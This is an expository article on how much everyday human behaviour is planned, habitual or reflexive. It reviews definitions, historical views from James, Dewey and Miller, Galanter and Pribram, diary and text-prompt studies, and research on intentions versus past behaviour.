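# How much of human behaviour is planned rather than habitual or reflexive

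## What counts as planned, habitual or reflexive

Some actions are planned, meaning that people do them because they have worked out what would follow. Others are habits, prompted by a familiar situation, and a few are reflexes, such as blinking at a puff of air, which happen before a person could choose. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over how much behaviour falls into each category. Studies in which people report their own behaviour through the day have put the habitual share at anywhere from about a third to nearly nine tenths.

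The low figures go back to Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), who in *Habits in Everyday Life* asked people to report hourly what they were doing and counted a behaviour as habitual if the person had performed it almost daily in a stable context. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) questioned 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week. They reported that habit prompted 65% of the behaviours and helped people carry out 88% of them. The two teams measured different properties, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than a doubling of habitual behaviour in 23 years. Much of the disagreement disappears once each property has its own name.

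### The basic terms

*Planning* is choosing an action by working out where each option would lead and comparing the results. Someone with a free Saturday is planning if they compare the beach (two hours of traffic, probable rain) with the museum (crowded, but dry) and pick the museum, even if the decision takes ten seconds.

*Goal-directed action* is a wider class, covering any action that depends on what the agent believes it will bring about and how much the agent now wants that outcome. A woman walking to the fridge for milk stops if her son calls out that the milk has run out, or if she remembers that she has just had a glass. Her walk was goal-directed, although she never compared it with other options.

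An *intention* is a settled aim to do something, whether or not planning produced it. A man who agrees, without weighing it up, to ring a friend on Sunday now intends to ring. Intentions come from promises, requests, moods and long custom as well as from planning, so a survey showing that people meant to do what they did shows little about how much they planned.

A *habit* is a learned link that makes a familiar situation prompt an action, whether or not the person still values the outcome. A man who has gone off sugar but still spoons it into his coffee every morning in his own kitchen has a habit in this sense. Researchers who study daily life can rarely test for this, because they would have to make the outcome undesirable and see whether the action stopped. Instead they measure how often a person does the thing, how constant the situation is, and how automatic the action feels, but these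 measures give conflicting results. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* proposes measuring how regularly people do something when they have the chance. On that measure, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the light on leaving a room, though it would hardly count as a habit by raw frequency.

Psychologists do not agree on what the word "habit" means. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, note that it has been applied to the behaviour, the tendency to behave that way, the automaticity of the behaviour and the underlying association between cue and action. They define it as a process in which a cue triggers an impulse to act, which a stronger intention can override. On their account, a person who always picks up the phone when it buzzes may leave it alone today because the intention to stay off it is stronger, yet still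 have the habit. Leeho, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The Habit Impulse*, conclude that current evidence cannot settle whether such an impulse is observable at all. Psychologists also disagree about whether habits involve goals. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, hold that the context triggers the response without a goal.

A *reflex* is a fast response to a stimulus that requires no choice and, in the simplest cases, no learning. For example, the pupil narrows in bright light, and the hand jerks back from a hot pan. Habits look similar to an observer because they also follow a cue, but people acquire them through repetition and can usually hold them back if they notice in time.

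*Automaticity* is the degree to which a process runs without attention, effort, awareness or control. A process can have some of these features without the others. A practised typist can stop in the middle of a word despite paying no attention to the keys, while someone who jumps at a loud bang is aware of jumping but unable to prevent it. A single study usually provides evidence about only one feature. For example, Wood and colleagues found that people doing habitual things tended to be thinking about something else, which is evidence about attention and at most indirect evidence about control.

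"Planned", "habitual" and "reflexive" describe different properties of an action: how the person chose it, whether they meant it, what triggered it and how much attention it takes. The terms therefore do not form a single scale, and more than one can apply to the same action. Gardner and colleagues call the choice between "habitual" and "intentional" a false dichotomy, and point out that people who intend to wear sunscreen are more likely to put it on if they also have the habit. People also use their habits on purpose, as when someone who does not much feel like exercising goes to the gym anyway, knowing that the usual routine will take over once they are there. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), a press release on the research by Rebar and colleagues, contrasts habit with choice in its headline, but reports that 46%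 of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with what the person intended.

### Starting an action and carrying it out

The figures of 65% and 88% describe the same behaviours at different stages. In *habitual instigation*, habit selects which action a person begins, while in *habitual execution*, habit carries the action through once it has been selected. In *Introducing the Habit Theory and Application Special Interest Group*, Gardner, Lally and Labudek credit the distinction to a 2016 paper on exercise by Phillips and Gardner, which separated habitually "deciding" to exercise from habitually "doing" it.

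Driving to work shows how an action can be habitual at one stage and deliberate at another. On a normal Tuesday, a commuter finishes breakfast, picks up her car keys and goes out to the car without considering the bus, so the instigation is habitual. The execution is habitual too, because she checks the mirror, changes gear and turns left at the church while thinking about a meeting. Her neighbour normally takes the train, but today there is a strike, so he compares the car with the bus and chooses the car. He drives with the same practised ease, so his trip combines planned instigation with habitual execution. If the road turns out to be icy, the commuter will steer with great care, and her trip will combine habitual instigation with deliberate execution.

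Within a habitual action, each step can cue the next. *Habits in Dual Process Models*, a chapter on habit and deliberation, describes how a person making coffee may have learned to add sugar when cued by both having added cream and seeing the coffee turn lighter. In Gardner and colleagues' similar analysis of showering, waking up cues the shower as a whole, then turning on the water cues soaking, which cues lathering. Psychologists say that repetition has "chunked" such a sequence, meaning that memory holds it as one unit.

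The complexity of a behaviour mostly affects how much thought it takes to carry out, rather than to start. A person can set off for a long run out of habit and still have to think about pace, traffic and a sore knee. *Some habits are more work than others* reports that people use more deliberate self-regulation for more complex behaviours, even when the habit of starting them is well established.

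The share of behaviour counted as habitual depends heavily on how researchers combine the two stages. According to Gardner and colleagues, most theorists call an action habitual only if habit both starts it and carries it out, whereas they themselves accept either. Rebar and colleagues' figures are 65% for one stage and 88% for the other. If both stages must be habitual, the habitual share is between 53% (the smallest possible overlap of the two figures) and 65%. If one stage is enough, the share is at least 88%. The choice of definition therefore changes the result by at least 23 percentage points in the same data.

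An action can be both planned and executed habitually, as the neighbour's trip was on the day of the strike, so 88% habitual execution does not leave only 12% for planning. Planning is instead an alternative to habitual instigation. The 35% of actions that are not habitually instigated are only a rough upper limit on planning, since people also begin things on a whim or because somebody asked them to.

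### One hour, counted in different units

A second difficulty, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the definitions, is that behaviour has no ready-made units from which to calculate shares. The following hour and its numbers are invented for illustration.

The commuter's alarm rings at 7:30. By 8:30 she has completed ten episodes: getting up (2 minutes), showering (8), dressing (5), making coffee (4), eating breakfast with the radio on (8), working out a route (3), brushing her teeth (2), collecting her things and locking up (2), driving (25) and parking (1). She does nine of these every weekday. The exception is working out a route, which she does today because the radio has reported that the bridge is closed. She compares the ring road, the train and staying at home, and chooses the ring road. She then drives it with her usual ease.

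| Unit | Total in the hour | Planned part | Planned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10 | 2 (working out the route, and the drive that came of it) | 20% |
| Minutes spent planning | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Minutes spent planning or doing what she had planned | 60 | 28 | 47% |
| Single movements | about 1,000 | 5 (the turns that leave her usual route) | 0.5% |
| Consequences, as minutes of delay avoided | 50 | 40 | 80% |

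The last row measures time saved. If she had driven to the bridge as usual, she would have lost 40 minutes in the queue. If her smooth routines during the rest of the hour saved another 10 minutes compared with a muddled morning, planning accounts for 40 of the 50 minutes saved.

The woman's behaviour is the same in every row, but her planned share ranges from 0.5 to 80 per cent. Each unit also has a weakness. Researchers decide where one episode ends and the next begins, and could just as well count the shower as six episodes. Counting movements almost inevitably favours habit, because people plan single movements only when learning something or recovering from an injury. The share of minutes depends on whether researchers classify the drive by how she chose it or by how she carried it out. Studies that prompt people at arbitrary moments measure something close to minutes, because a prompt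 is more likely to fall during a 25-minute drive than during 2 minutes of brushing teeth.

When people ask how much of life is planned, perhaps most of them care about consequences, but consequences are the hardest to count because counting them means comparing what happened with something that did not. The 80% comes from comparing her morning with a slower one. If we compared it instead with a morning on which she failed to brake at a red light, her driving habits would account for nearly everything that mattered.

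The table also leaves out earlier decisions. On a day with the bridge open, the planned share would be zero in every row, yet she may have chosen the house, the job and the usual route six years ago after carefully comparing the alternatives. Gardner and colleagues suggest that strong and lasting intentions probably drive the repetition that builds habits, so a habit often reflects an old intention. Whether such a morning counts as planned depends on how far back one looks.

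### From James to Miller, Galanter and Pribram

The highest estimate on record, and one of the oldest, comes from *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899) by the American psychologist and philosopher William James. He told an audience of teachers that "ninety-nine hundredths or, possibly, nine hundred and ninety-nine thousandths" of what people do between rising and going to bed is "purely automatic and habitual". He had no data and did not claim to have any. His examples were dressing, eating, greeting people, raising one's hat and using stock phrases. These are small acts that recur all day, so counting them will give a result much like the table's row for single movements. He added that the lecture itself was an example, since he could hear himself slipping into sentences from his own printed chapter on habit.

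James still saw a role for deliberation. He advised teachers to make as much of daily life as possible habitual so that the higher powers of the mind would be free for their own work, and he pitied the man who has to deliberate over every cup he drinks and every cigar he lights. In a later chapter, he distinguished a broad sense of "will", which includes instinctive and automatic acts, from a narrow sense, which covers only acts that require a distinct idea and a deliberate decision beforehand. The 99% of activity he attributed to habit falls under the broad sense. Bermúdez and Felletti (2021), in *Introduction*, remark that even if James was wrong by half, habitual action would still be pervasive, and they complain that philosophers of action have barely discussed it.

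James thought that such routines were fixed enough to count almost as reflexes. The philosopher John Dewey had argued against that way of thinking in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), three years before the talks appeared in print. He criticised psychologists for dividing behaviour into a stimulus, a central process and a response, as if these were separate things in a row. He used a stock example from James's own textbook, in which a child sees a candle, reaches for it, is burned by the flame and pulls back. On the usual account, the light is a stimulus to reaching and the burn is a stimulus to withdrawal.

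Dewey replied that the sequence starts with the act of looking, which already involves moving the eyes and head. Looking guides the hand, and reaching in turn keeps the eyes on the candle. The burn then changes what the child sees, because the light now means pain. He therefore called behaviour "a circuit, not an arc". The stimulus also depends on what the person was already doing. A sudden noise, for example, is a different stimulus to somebody reading, hunting or keeping watch alone at night.

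Dewey granted that in a well-formed habit, such as walking, each step sets off the next in an orderly way. But he thought it a mistake to call the sequence a reflex arc, because the whole of it is adapted to getting somewhere. In his account, conscious choice enters when the order breaks down. A child who has reached for bright lights and sometimes been amused, sometimes found food and sometimes been burned does not know whether to reach again, and this doubt about what to do is also a doubt about what kind of light it is. Dewey argued from examples and ran no experiment, but his point matters for any attempt to count behaviours, because it implies that the observer decides where one response ends and the next begins.

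By the middle of the twentieth century behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable stimuli and responses, dominated the field in America. Edward Tolman disagreed, holding that even a rat in a maze builds a map of its surroundings. His critic Edwin Guthrie answered that this theory leaves the rat "buried in thought", because it does not explain how having a map leads to movement. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) sided with Tolman but accepted that Guthrie had found a gap between knowing and acting, which they filled with plans. They proposed replacing the reflex arc with a unit called Test-Operate-Test-Exit, or TOTE. A person driving in a nail checks whether it is flush with the wood (test), hits it if it is not (operate), checks again (test) and stops when it is flush (exit). A larger job contains many such loops nested inside one another.

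*Images and Plans*, the opening chapter of Miller, Galanter and Pribram's book, describes an ordinary day in which a person moves about in "a protective shell of morning habits" and decides, while brushing his teeth, to answer some letters after lunch. He does not list the letters or picture himself finding a stamp, and he takes each step when the time comes. As the terms are used here, he has formed an intention but may not have planned, since he compared no options. Miller, Galanter and Pribram used "plan" for anything, however sketchy, that organises a sequence of acts towards an end. In that sense taking a shower involves a plan too, and a researcher who counted such plans would find them in most of the behaviour that James attributed to habit.

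## Diary and phone-prompt studies of everyday life

James was guessing, and Miller, Galanter and Pribram described an imaginary day. To count real behaviour, researchers have to interrupt people and ask what they are doing, a method psychologists call experience sampling or ecological momentary assessment. The best-known percentages come from two such studies, one using paper diaries and the other text messages.

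### Hourly diaries

Wood and colleagues gave psychology students at Texas A&M University wristwatches that chimed on the hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. In a one-day study, 70 students recorded a single behaviour each time. In a two-day study, 209 students could list everything they were doing at once, such as eating, watching television and talking to a flatmate. All of them later answered further questions about their entries. The researchers discarded the diaries of another 35 students, who had filled in the form wrongly or after the event.

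The researchers classified each behaviour by the student's ratings of how often they had done it in the past month and how often they did it in the same physical place, not by the student's opinion of what had caused it. A behaviour counted as a habit if it got the top rating on both scales, "just about every day" and "usually in the same location". Habits made up 35% of behaviours in the one-day study and 43% in the two-day study. Wood and colleagues had expected the second figure to be higher, because students who could name only one activity, as in the one-day study, would probably name the one taking up their attention and leave out background activities, which are more often habitual.

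The share varied widely from one kind of activity to another, as the results of the two-day study show.

| Activity | Share of all entries | Share of these classed as habits |
|---|---|---|
| School work | 32% | 32% |
| Entertainment, news and information | 14% | 54% |
| Social interaction | 10% | 47% |
| Eating and drinking | 7% | 46% |
| Hygiene and appearance | 4% | 88% |
| Transport | 4% | 58% |
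| Going to sleep and waking | 3% | 81% |
| Exercise | 1% | 44% |
| Paid work | 1% | 55% |
| Cleaning | 1% | 21% |
| Relaxing | 1% | 48% |
| Other | 21% | 32% |

The overall figure therefore depends on which activities fill the participants' days, as well as on how habitually they do each one. School work made up nearly a third of the entries and was seldom habitual. Of the remaining entries, about 48% were habitual. The hourly chimes were also more likely to catch long activities than short ones, so hygiene, the most habitual category, made up only 4% of entries.

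Students also keep unusual timetables, so Quinn and Wood repeated the diary study with a community sample in *Habits Across the Lifespan* (2005), an unpublished manuscript. *Habits—A Repeat Performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) summarised both sets of diaries and put the habitual share at about 45%. That figure does not seem to be limited to undergraduates.

The rule is a less certain measure of habit, because it can count behaviour that requires thought and miss behaviour that doesn't. A student who works through new calculus problems at the same desk every afternoon has a habit by this definition, though each problem needs fresh thought. A man who checks his phone in queues, on buses and in bed may have a strong habit, but it would not count because he does it in many places. Laundry that a woman does every Sunday without thinking would not count either, because she doesn't do it "just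 about every day", which may be why cleaning came out as the least habitual activity. The diaries are good evidence of how much behaviour people repeat daily in a fixed place. For evidence that this behaviour was automatic, Wood and colleagues looked at what the students were thinking.

### Thinking about something else

Two raters judged whether each thought in the diaries matched the behaviour it accompanied, and they counted even loosely related thoughts as matches. A student who was eating counted as thinking about eating whether his thought was about how good the bread was or that he ought to eat better and get back into shape. In the two-day study, participants were thinking about something unrelated during 51% of habitual acts and 36% of other acts. In the one-day study, the figures were 60% and 29%.

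Roughly 22% of the students' behaviour was both habitual and accompanied by unrelated thoughts, since 43% of it was habitual and they were thinking of something else during 51% of those habitual acts. Popular accounts often give the figure as 43%, which covers all the habitual acts. The 22% is approximate because Wood and colleagues averaged their percentages over participants and could not code every entry, but the one-day study gives nearly the same answer (35% of 60%, or 21%).

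Non-habitual acts made up 57% of the total, and the students were thinking about something else during 36% of them, which comes to about 21% of all behaviour. So nearly half of what they did while thinking about something else was not habitual by the study's own definition. Absent-mindedness was more common during habits, but it does not reliably show whether a particular act was habitual.

The kind of activity does not seem to explain the difference, although showering takes less thought than writing an essay however often a person does either. Wood and colleagues checked this by looking only at watching television and driving, which were habits in about half of the entries. People were thinking about something else in 64% of the habitual entries and 46% of the rest. This 18-point gap is slightly larger than the 15-point gap for behaviour as a whole.

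The two-day study also included the closest thing in the diaries to a measure of planning. At the follow-up session, students rated how much they had thought about each behaviour before doing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a lot). The average was 2.2, and habits scored about 0.6 lower than other behaviours. If 43% of behaviours were habits, the averages were about 1.9 for habits and 2.5 for other behaviours, both below the scale's midpoint of 3. On average, students remembered giving rather little advance thought even to the 57% of behaviour that was not habitual, so we can't assume they planned it. The thought they did give it may not have been planning either, since a student might spend time dreading a lecture without planning anything.

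The students also rated their habitual behaviours about 0.7 points lower than their other behaviours, on a five-point scale, for importance to their personal goals. In the one-day study, they felt pride in 13% of habitual acts and 23% of the others. Weighting each act by its importance to the person would therefore reduce habit's share of behaviour.

### Six text messages a day

Rebar and colleagues used a different test of habit, asking people directly how automatic their behaviour was. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest description of the procedure. It evidently uses the same data, since the number of people, the two countries and the total of 3,755 reports all match. The 105 volunteers, aged 18 to 73, had responded to posts on social media. Of these, 76 lived in Australia and 29 in the UK, and 71% were women. Each chose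 six two-hour windows a day. A text message arrived at a random time within each window, and they had half an hour to answer it. They completed about 85% of the surveys, encouraged by gift vouchers that were worth more for people who answered most of the messages.

Their days were more varied than those of the Texas students. According to CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025), a summary from a participating institution, 21.7% of the reports concerned employment, education or volunteering, 17.9% housework or childcare, 17.2% screen time and 10.7% eating or drinking.

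Rebar (2025), writing for a general audience in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, explains that people answered four questions at each prompt. They described what they had been doing, and rated how far they had started it without conscious thought, how far they were performing it automatically, and how much they had wanted to do it. For the question about starting, they rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether the decision to do the behaviour was something "I did automatically" and something "I did without thinking". The average of these two ratings was the score for habitual instigation.

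Rebar and colleagues reached the headline figure of 65% by dividing these scores, which were on a seven-point scale, into habitual and not habitual, and the figure depends heavily on where the line falls. The average score was 4.34, barely above the midpoint of 4, so the typical behaviour was neither clearly automatic nor clearly deliberate. If the scores followed a bell curve with the average and spread that McLaurin and colleagues give, about 57% of them would lie above 4 and about 36% above 5. These percentages are illustrative, not results of the study, but they suggest that moving the line by one point could change the habitual share by about 20 percentage points.

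The figure of 88% for habitual execution is less striking than it looks, because a behaviour qualified if habit helped with any part of it. The website Silicon Canals, in an account of the study, gives the example of someone jogging along an unfamiliar route, who watches for the next turn but does not think about moving their legs. By this standard almost everything an adult does should qualify, because adults do not think about how to chew, type or climb stairs. It is perhaps more surprising that 12% did not qualify.

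Participants seem to have distinguished between the two questions. When they were exercising, they were more likely than usual to say they had started the activity out of habit, but less likely to say they were carrying it out by habit. If they had been reporting only a general sense of being on autopilot, the two ratings would have risen or fallen together.

More than two thirds of the variation in habit scores was within the same person from one moment to the next, rather than between people. Only two of the 105 participants said that they always acted intentionally and never out of habit, according to Rebar. A single figure for how habitual people are therefore leaves out how much each person varies during the day. McLaurin and colleagues tested whether tiredness might be one reason for this variation. When people were sleepier than usual, their behaviour was slightly more habitual. A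 rise of one point on a ten-point sleepiness scale went with a rise of 0.14 on the seven-point habit scale, and sleepiness explained only 2% of the variation.

Young (2025), in *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?*, reports that the team considered the two-thirds figure especially notable because it was well above the earlier 35–43%. But the two teams measured different things, and Rebar and colleagues did not separately track repetition. If a guest in a house he has never visited before says he took a biscuit without thinking, his act would count towards the 65% without being a habit in the sense of a learned link. Locking a door or flicking a switch, by contrast, is over too quickly for a text message to catch, and Silicon Canals notes that the researchers suspect they undercounted such tiny habits.

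### Habit and intention in the same act

Rebar and colleagues also found that 76% of behaviours were in line with what the person intended. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction, using the University of Surrey's figure of 46% for behaviours that were both habitual and in line with intention.

| | In line with intention | Not in line with intention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit started it | 46% | 19% | 65% |
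| Habit did not start it | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Total | 76% | 24% | 100% |

Published accounts of the study confirm the 30% but not the 19%. Silicon Canals and *Life on autopilot* (2025), a news article, both give 17% for behaviours that were habitual but not intended, and rounding cannot explain the whole difference. The most likely explanation is that the 17% covers a narrower group. Young's article describes about one sixth of behaviours as both started and carried out by habit while not matching the person's goals, whereas the 19% also includes things that people began out of habit and then had to do with some care. If 17% is right for all habitual but unintended behaviours, the share that was neither habitual nor intended rises from 5% to about 7%. With either figure, habit started something that people had not intended in fewer than one report in five.

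According to the Surrey press release, the 46% overlap suggests that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt habits that conflict with them. The table supports this idea less than it appears to. If habit and intention were unrelated, 65% of the intended behaviours would still be habitual by chance, which is 49% of all behaviour and slightly more than the observed overlap. Most of the behaviours that habit started were in line with intention (71%), but the share was higher among those that habit did not start (86%). People may still have formed many of these habits on purpose, but one week of data cannot show that.

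The 76% is weak evidence of planning, because people can intend things they never planned. Descriptions of the survey question also vary. Young writes that participants rated how far the action matched an existing plan or goal, Silicon Canals reports that they said whether they had "a plan or a goal" to act, and Rebar writes that they said how much they had wanted to do it. A man watching football on a Saturday could agree with all three because he generally aims to relax at weekends, even if that aim played no part in his turning on the television that day.

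The behaviours most likely to have been planned are the 30% that people intended and that habit did not start. Rebar describes these as things that people had "consciously chosen to do". That is a reasonable guess, but the survey had no question about whether people had considered any alternative or thought about where the behaviour would lead. Even if they had planned all of these things, the upper limit on planning would fall from 35% of behaviour to 30%. This limit leaves out anything a person planned earlier and then started automatically when the time came, which would appear in the table as habit.

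### Thoughts about the future

Studies that classify what people are doing also miss the planning they do at the same time. In the Texas diaries, one student was driving while thinking about "all I had to accomplish today", and another was lifting weights while wondering where to go for spring break. Either student could have been planning, and may have had attention to spare because the activity needed so little of it. Wood and colleagues gave both as examples of thoughts unrelated to the behaviour, which a reader who saw only the statistics might take for signs of mindlessness.

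A few researchers have therefore sampled thoughts instead of actions. In *Frequency, Characteristics and Functions of Future-Oriented Thoughts in Daily Life*, D'Argembeau, Renaud and Van der Linden (2011) asked people to note each time they noticed themselves thinking about the future. Participants recorded about 59 of these thoughts on a typical day, or one every 16 waking minutes. Some of the thoughts were for planning an action or making a decision, but others had different functions.

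Noticing one's own thoughts all day is demanding, and being told to watch for thoughts about the future may well produce more of them. In *Everyday Thoughts in Time*, Baumeister, Hofmann, Summerville and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by contacting two community samples at random moments and asking about their most recent thought, whatever it was about. In about 9,000 reports, people often thought about the present and the future but rarely about the past. Their thoughts about the future often involved plans and goals.

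Frequent planning thoughts do not show that habit is less widespread than the diaries suggest, because the thought-sampling studies measure a share of thoughts and the diaries measure a share of actions. One share cannot be converted into the other, since a minute of thought may settle what a family does for a fortnight, while an hour of it may lead to no action. Neither design tracks which thoughts lead to actions. What people call planning in such a survey is also broader than comparing options by their consequences, and would probably include remembering to buy stamps. The thought-sampling studies do show that people can plan while carrying out a habit, so a habitual action recorded in a diary does not mean that the person was not planning anything at the time.

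### Activities that circumstances impose

Much of an ordinary day is set by an employer, a timetable or a small child rather than by habit or the person's own plan. In the two-day Texas study, students rated possible causes of each behaviour from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a lot). On average, they gave 3.25 to its being the right time and 3.17 to the situation they were in, compared with 2.61 for causes within themselves, such as liking to do it, and 2.08 for another person's influence.

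Behaviour that follows a fixed timetable can also involve both planning and habit. A student at a ten o'clock lecture may have chosen the course carefully in the spring, walked to the hall out of habit, and still be right to say that she is there because it is ten o'clock. The ratings do not measure how often people felt forced to act against their will, since a person can also welcome a situation that leaves only one sensible thing to do.

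The students gave the situation less credit for their habits than for other things they did, by 0.42 points. Most theories of habit hold that the situation triggers the behaviour, so people with insight into their own habits should give it more credit. The students also gave less credit to other people, by 0.73 points, and perhaps slightly less to themselves. Wood and colleagues suggest that the ratings were low because people pay little attention to habitual behaviour while they are doing it and are unsure afterwards why they did it.

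### Whether people know what made them act

This kind of uncertainty is a problem for any survey that asks people to report their own automatic behaviour. The two statements about acting "automatically" and "without thinking" come from the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index, a four-item questionnaire common in habit research. Nobody can observe a mental link between a cue and an action, so its items cover what McLaurin and colleagues call the "symptoms" of habit, such as starting something without effort or awareness.

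People often have to infer the answer to such a question. A woman who finds that she has locked the front door, but cannot remember turning the key, concludes that she did it automatically. She may be right, or she may have thought about it at the time and forgotten. A text message that asks about the present moment leaves less time for forgetting, although people can forget a small decision within half an hour. McLaurin and colleagues cite evidence that people generally understand the items and that their answers predict behaviour in ways consistent with habit theory. They also acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether people can report their habits at all.

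Another approach is to ask people only for facts they can know without insight into their own minds. Wood and colleagues asked about frequency and location. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* uses ratings of regularity from 0 to 100. Such questions are easier to answer accurately, but the answers do not show whether habit produced the behaviour. Someone who eats porridge every morning because she has thought hard about her health will score as high as someone who reaches for the packet without thinking.

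The most direct test of people's insight into their habits is Mazar and Wood's *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022), which compared what people said had driven their behaviour with what actually predicted it. Mazar and Wood suspected that people credit their behaviour to inner states, such as mood, even when habit is at least as important, because they prefer explanations that put them in charge.

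In one study, Mazar and Wood followed the coffee drinking of 112 American college students. According to the newsletter Every, the students received a prompt every two hours for a week with questions about their coffee. Mazar and Wood could then test how well habit strength predicted whether a student had coffee, and compare the result with the student's own explanation. Suppose a student drinks coffee at nine every morning in the same kitchen, however well she has slept. If she says she had today's cup because she was tired, her explanation sounds sensible, but tiredness has little effect on whether she drinks coffee.

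The other study was an online experiment with 809 adults. Participants first practised pressing one button until it became habitual. They then pressed either that button or a different one to indicate whether they would give up some of their time to help the researchers. If practice itself affects the decision, people should be more willing to help when the familiar button means yes, even though the button has no bearing on whether helping is a good idea.

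In both studies, habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states did, and Mazar and Wood found a substantial gap between this and the causes people perceived. The coffee study has a weakness, which is that people who love coffee drink it often and so develop strong habits. Habit strength may then predict the next cup partly because it reflects a lasting taste for coffee, and a student who says "I had it because I like it" would not be wrong. The experiment avoids this problem because nobody has a lasting taste for one button over another. But pressing a button is a tiny act, mistakes had no consequences, and the habit was only minutes old. The experiment therefore shows that people can overlook a habit's influence, but not how often they do so in everyday life.

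If people tend to attribute habitual actions to their intentions, the 76% figure for actions in line with intention is probably too high. Silicon Canals makes the same point and traces it to a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often do not know the true causes of their behaviour. It is less clear that the 65% figure for habit is too low, because Rebar and colleagues' participants readily said that they had started most things without thinking. People seem willing to admit that they acted without thinking, yet they give a reason for the same action when someone asks why they did it.

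Repeatedly asking people about their behaviour may also make them more reflective and so change their answers, as *Life on autopilot* points out, and Rebar and colleagues sent each participant 42 messages in a week. The volunteers were probably also more conscientious than average, which might make their behaviour more intentional than other people's, or more habitual, since conscientious people form habits more readily. Because these errors could push the result either way, the second digit of "65%" means very little. There is firmer evidence that habit starts a large part of everyday behaviour and that people usually do not mind this.

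## Predicting behaviour from intentions, past behaviour and phone records

People often misjudge why they have just done something, so many researchers ask an easier question: what they intend to do. A week or two later, the researchers check whether they did it. If people act on their intentions, those intentions should predict their behaviour, and changing the intentions should change the behaviour. If habit controls their behaviour, what they did last month should predict it better, and changing their intentions should have little effect.

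People's intentions can correctly predict their behaviour without causing it. A woman who drinks coffee every morning will probably say, if asked, that she intends to drink coffee tomorrow. She will be right, but habit could explain both the coffee and her answer. People can also intend things they never planned, so studies of intention are at best indirect evidence of planning.

### Frequent acts and rare acts

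Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, combined 64 studies that measured how often people had done something in the past. In a typical study, people aged 17 to 25 answered one question about past frequency and another about intention, and a week or two later they reported what they had done since. Later behaviour had a correlation of 0.54 with intentions and 0.39 with past behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

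Ouellette and Wood expected the balance between intentions and past behaviour to depend on the kind of behaviour. They compared acts that people can do every day or week in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt, drinking milk or going to church, with acts that come up once or twice a year in changing circumstances, such as voting, giving blood or getting a flu jab. They estimated how well past behaviour predicted later behaviour among people with equal intentions, and how well intentions predicted it among people with the same past behaviour.

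| | Frequent acts, stable settings | Rare acts, unstable settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of past with later behaviour | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Correlation of intention with later behaviour | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of past behaviour with intention | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Weight of past behaviour, with intention held constant | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Weight of intention, with past behaviour held constant | 0.27 | 0.62 |
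| Study results combined | 8 | 6 |

A weight of 0.45 means that if two people have the same intention but one has a past frequency one standard deviation higher, that person will score 0.45 standard deviations higher on later behaviour. Past behaviour has a larger weight than intention for frequent acts and a smaller weight for rare ones, as Ouellette and Wood predicted.

The contrast is less stark in the correlations, where intention on its own predicts frequent acts nearly as well as rare ones (0.59 against 0.67). Its weight for frequent acts is low largely because it overlaps so much with past behaviour (a correlation of 0.70). The weight is (0.59 − 0.64 × 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70²), or about 0.28 (0.27 with unrounded inputs). If the overlap had been 0.40, as it was for rare acts, the same formula would have given a weight of 0.40.

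The correlations also show that past behaviour and intention together account for about 45% of the variation in how often people did the frequent acts. Of those 45 percentage points, 10 are unique to past behaviour, 4 are unique to intention, and 31 are shared. Nobody can assign the shared points to either cause, because a man who goes to the gym because he intends to will give the same answers as a man who says he intends to go because he always does.

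Some people seem to work out their intentions from what they remember doing. Past behaviour correlated with intention at 0.64 in studies that asked about past behaviour first, compared with 0.41 in studies that asked about intention first. Being reminded of what they usually do apparently led people to say they meant to go on doing it.

In a follow-up, Ouellette asked 141 students what they always did before watching television and before recycling. She treated students who listed at least two things as having a stable setting for the activity, and compared them with students who listed none. Three weeks later, the students reported by telephone how often they had done each activity. Only past behaviour predicted what students did in stable settings, while only intention predicted it in unstable ones. When Ouellette also accounted for whether students thought of themselves as regular viewers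 or recyclers, past behaviour still predicted both activities in stable settings. In unstable settings, intention still predicted recycling, but television viewing was now predicted by how students saw themselves rather than by intention. The groups with stable settings were small, with 33 students for television and nine for recycling.

Later research gives the theory mixed support. In *The theory of planned behaviour and breast self examination*, habit strength predicted self-examination only among women who did it often and in a stable context. But when Hagger, Polet and Lintunen combined studies of many health behaviours, they found no significant difference between frequent and infrequent acts. Including past behaviour did reduce the estimated effect of intention. It is therefore fairly certain that past behaviour improves the prediction, but much less certain that it does so mainly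 where habits can form.

### Ajzen's objection

The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour offers an explanation that does not involve habit. It holds that people's intentions come from their attitudes, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have, and that people act on those intentions as far as they are able. On this theory, past behaviour should not improve predictions once researchers have measured intention and control properly. Ajzen remarked in 1987 that saying someone arrives on time because he is punctual explains little.

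Ajzen later argued that the extra contribution of past behaviour comes largely from poor measurement. Researchers usually ask how often a person exercised in the past fortnight, then ask the same question on the same scale a fortnight later, but they measure intention on a different scale, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". The two reports of behaviour will then match each other better than either matches the intention. People may also have unrealistic intentions, or change their minds after answering. He added that doing something often doesn't prove it is a habit, because someone may have a good reason to do it every day.

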